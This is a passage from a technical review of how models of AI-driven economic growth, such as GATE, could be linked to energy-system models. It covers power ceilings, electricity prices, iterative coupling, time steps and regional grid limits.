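Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, in *Feeding the Machine*, come closer to a power ceiling. Their system-dynamics model, which tracks how quantities build up through feedback loops, follows data centres from 1980 to 2060. Companies can build only part of what they want:

share of desired data centres built = the smaller of (available grid power ÷ power required) and (available chips ÷ chips required)

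Electricity prices come from a separate energy model and affect the price of computing, which affects demand. When energy costs rise relative to the price of computing, operators switch to more efficient chips. Growing demand leads to more investment in the grid, after a delay. All the price and supply feedbacks that GATE lacks are therefore present, although data-centre demand does not change the electricity price.

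In the base run, the grid can add up to 15 gigawatts a year for data centres, and this limit never binds. When Özgün and colleagues reduced grid availability to 50% and 25%, AI had less power capacity from the 2030s, while general-purpose data centres were unaffected. Demand in the base run is far too low for a takeoff. Data centres' energy use grows about 4% a year, slightly more than quadrupling between 2025 and 2060, whereas AI's power capacity has recently doubled every year. Revenue encourages companies to build more data centres, but it depends on internet users and their willingness to pay, and the model doesn't include the automation of other work.

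AI can also change how much energy the rest of the economy uses. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, estimated this for US commercial buildings, industry and transport. For the energy used in work that AI could affect, their calculation at full adoption is:

change in energy use = exposed energy × ((1 − energy saving) × (1 + extra activity) − 1)

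If AI cuts the energy used per unit of freight by 15%, for example, but lower costs lead to 25% more freight, energy use rises by about 6%. He and colleagues found a small saving in commercial buildings and large increases in industry and transport. The net increase was equivalent to about 630 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range of 150 to 1,200. For comparison, US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023. Much of the increase would be fuel rather than electricity, so a modeller should not subtract all of it from the power available to AI.

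Industry and transport used more energy in over 99% of the simulations, mostly because of the assumptions. Energy use rises only if the demand multiplier is above roughly 0.8, and He and colleagues drew the multipliers for both sectors from between 1.5 and 2.5. They based this range on studies of earlier technologies because no evidence specific to AI exists yet. In the simulations, energy prices do not respond to the extra demand.

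*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. A planner divides output among consumption, ordinary investment and AI investment, much as in GATE. AI raises productivity growth and automates tasks, and the extra output allows more investment in AI. The other models lack this link from automation to AI investment.

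The resulting model, DICE-AI, has no energy sector, so electricity can never run short or become more expensive. Each dollar of AI capital produces a certain amount of carbon dioxide, initially 0.23 kilograms. Growth is much slower than in GATE. In the more optimistic scenario, output per person grows by 4.1% a year in 2100, and AI adds 0.8°C of warming if climate policy stays weak.

| Study | Main outside assumptions | What the model calculates | Electricity price or supply limit | Does automation increase AI investment? |
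|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Energy per operation, elasticities | AI services, electricity use, emissions | Price, from competition for supply | No |
| Bogmans and colleagues | Data-centre power demand | Prices, output, emissions | Both | No |
| Özgün and colleagues | Internet use, electricity prices | Data centres, chips, power use | Limit; outside price | No |
| He and colleagues | AI adoption, energy savings, extra activity | Energy use outside data centres | Neither | No |
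| Ye and colleagues | How strongly AI affects productivity and emissions | AI investment, output, warming | Neither | Yes |

### How to link a takeoff model to an energy model

No model in the table combines GATE's investment loop with a detailed power supply. Modellers could run GATE and an energy model in turn, using each one's results as inputs to the other, instead of building a combined model from scratch.

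Energy researchers already link energy models to models of economic growth. *Macro-economy (MACRO)*, in the MESSAGE documentation, describes one such link between MESSAGE, an energy supply model, and MACRO, a growth model that sets savings and investment over time. MESSAGE supplies the total cost of energy and the value of an extra unit of each kind. MACRO uses these to calculate how much energy the economy would buy, and MESSAGE then finds the cheapest way to provide it.

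For GATE, the procedure would be:

1. Add an electricity bill and a power ceiling to GATE, and run it with initial guesses for both.
2. Convert physical compute into electricity demand for each year and region, using the efficiency of each generation of chips. Use GATE's output to estimate energy demand in the rest of the economy.
3. Run the energy model with both demands to find the electricity price and the most power that AI could get each year.
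4. Put the new price and limit into GATE, and run it again.
5. Repeat until the price, the limit and AI's electricity use stop changing.

GATE needs the limit on electricity supply as well as the price. For example, GATE's plan might call for 300 gigawatts in 2030 when utilities can supply only 150, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. With only the price added, the next run would still call for almost 300 gigawatts, because electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. Adding the limit makes the planner buy fewer chips and lets the solver calculate what an extra kilowatt-hour would be worth.

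If an extra kilowatt-hour is worth a dollar to AI, the energy model should be able to choose expensive sources that developers can build quickly, such as solar panels with batteries. These might raise the limit to 180 gigawatts in the next round. The process is complete when AI uses no more power than is available and an extra kilowatt-hour is worth no more to AI than it would cost to supply, though the value can stay above the cost if construction times prevent further expansion.

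*Bidirectional coupling of a long-term integrated assessment model REMIND v3.0.0* (Gong, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) links REMIND, a global model of energy and the economy, to an hourly model of Germany's power sector, and shows why both need price information. Earlier projects had usually fixed the number of power stations in the detailed model, which distorted its prices. Gong and colleagues had both models calculate what to build and passed back the market value of each type of generation. The models' shares for each type ended up within 5% of each other in a simple version, and within 6% to 7% with storage and flexible demand.

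Other evidence suggests that repeated runs of linked models usually converge. *From linking to integration of energy system models* (2018) tested four ways of linking an energy model to an economic one, and all four reached the same solution in every case. *Decarbonisation of industry and the energy system* (2024) stops the runs when average prices barely change between rounds and the total change in electricity use is below one terawatt-hour per region.

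GATE would be a harder case, because its planner can change investment by trillions of dollars from one run to the next. MACRO uses a straight-line approximation of energy costs that is accurate only near the final solution, so a large jump in demand would make it unreliable. Changing the price and limit by only part of the calculated difference in each round should help. The modeller would also have to remove power stations from GATE's stock of ordinary capital, or the combined model would count their cost twice.

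### Time steps and foresight

*Economic activity*, part of the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium's model documentation, lists GCAM's default time step as five years. If compute keeps growing 2.6-fold annually, it grows 119-fold in that time. Most of a takeoff, including an entire shortage, could therefore happen within a single step. Modellers would need annual steps, at least for AI and the power sector.

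The models also differ in how much their decision-makers know about the future. According to IAMC's *Energy*, GCAM solves one period at a time, and investors who consider future profits estimate them from current prices. REMIND's decision-makers plan over many decades, so it would better match GATE's default planner, which has perfect foresight. GCAM would suit a version of GATE with uncertain investors.

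### Regional grids

GATE treats the world as one economy, but a data centre needs power at a particular place. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, added the same 5 gigawatts of demand at six places on a model of the Texas grid. Without new infrastructure, the electricity shortfall from May to October was about 0.03 terawatt-hours in Houston and 18.7 terawatt-hours in Childress. The Childress shortfall is about 85% of the most electricity that 5 gigawatts of data centres could use in those months.

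A single national limit would hide this difference and would depend on what else the energy model allows people to build. Zhou and colleagues found that serving 38.9 gigawatts of planned Texas data centres with only new generators and batteries would cost an average of $16.7 billion a year. Expanding transmission as well reduced the cost to $4.5 billion. When new gas plants were allowed beside the data centres, each approach cost about $4.3 billion. A modeller should therefore divide GATE's compute among regions and let developers choose sites with spare power, while keeping some computing close to its users.

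### Growth outside the models' experience

GCAM can reproduce almost any path for economic output, because users can choose the productivity growth that produces it, but its other parameters may not be reliable when growth is very fast. In GATE, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Five years at that rate would make it 2.8 times as large, and with Kim and colleagues' baseline income elasticity, demand for AI services would rise 13-fold if prices stayed the same. Evidence from ordinary growth can't show whether demand would rise that much.

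Assumptions about prices cause a similar problem. Crosier and colleagues built a small model of the Texas electricity market that could stand in for a full energy model in early tests. With no new supply, the wholesale price doubles in ten years, from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour. Data centres in this model stop buying electricity at $150 per megawatt-hour, or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the owner of an idle $40,000 chip could afford to pay up to $1.22 per kilowatt-hour. A linked model should therefore take AI's willingness to pay from GATE and use the energy model mainly for supply and for other customers.

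Automation will also change energy supply. Energy models base construction costs and times on human workers and existing factories, whereas in GATE, AI gradually automates the design and construction of power stations. Modellers would have to adjust those costs and times as automation advances, with little evidence to guide them. No one appears to have published a test of an energy-system model at GATE's growth rates. A linked model's results would be most credible for the first few years of a takeoff, when people still build most of the power supply.
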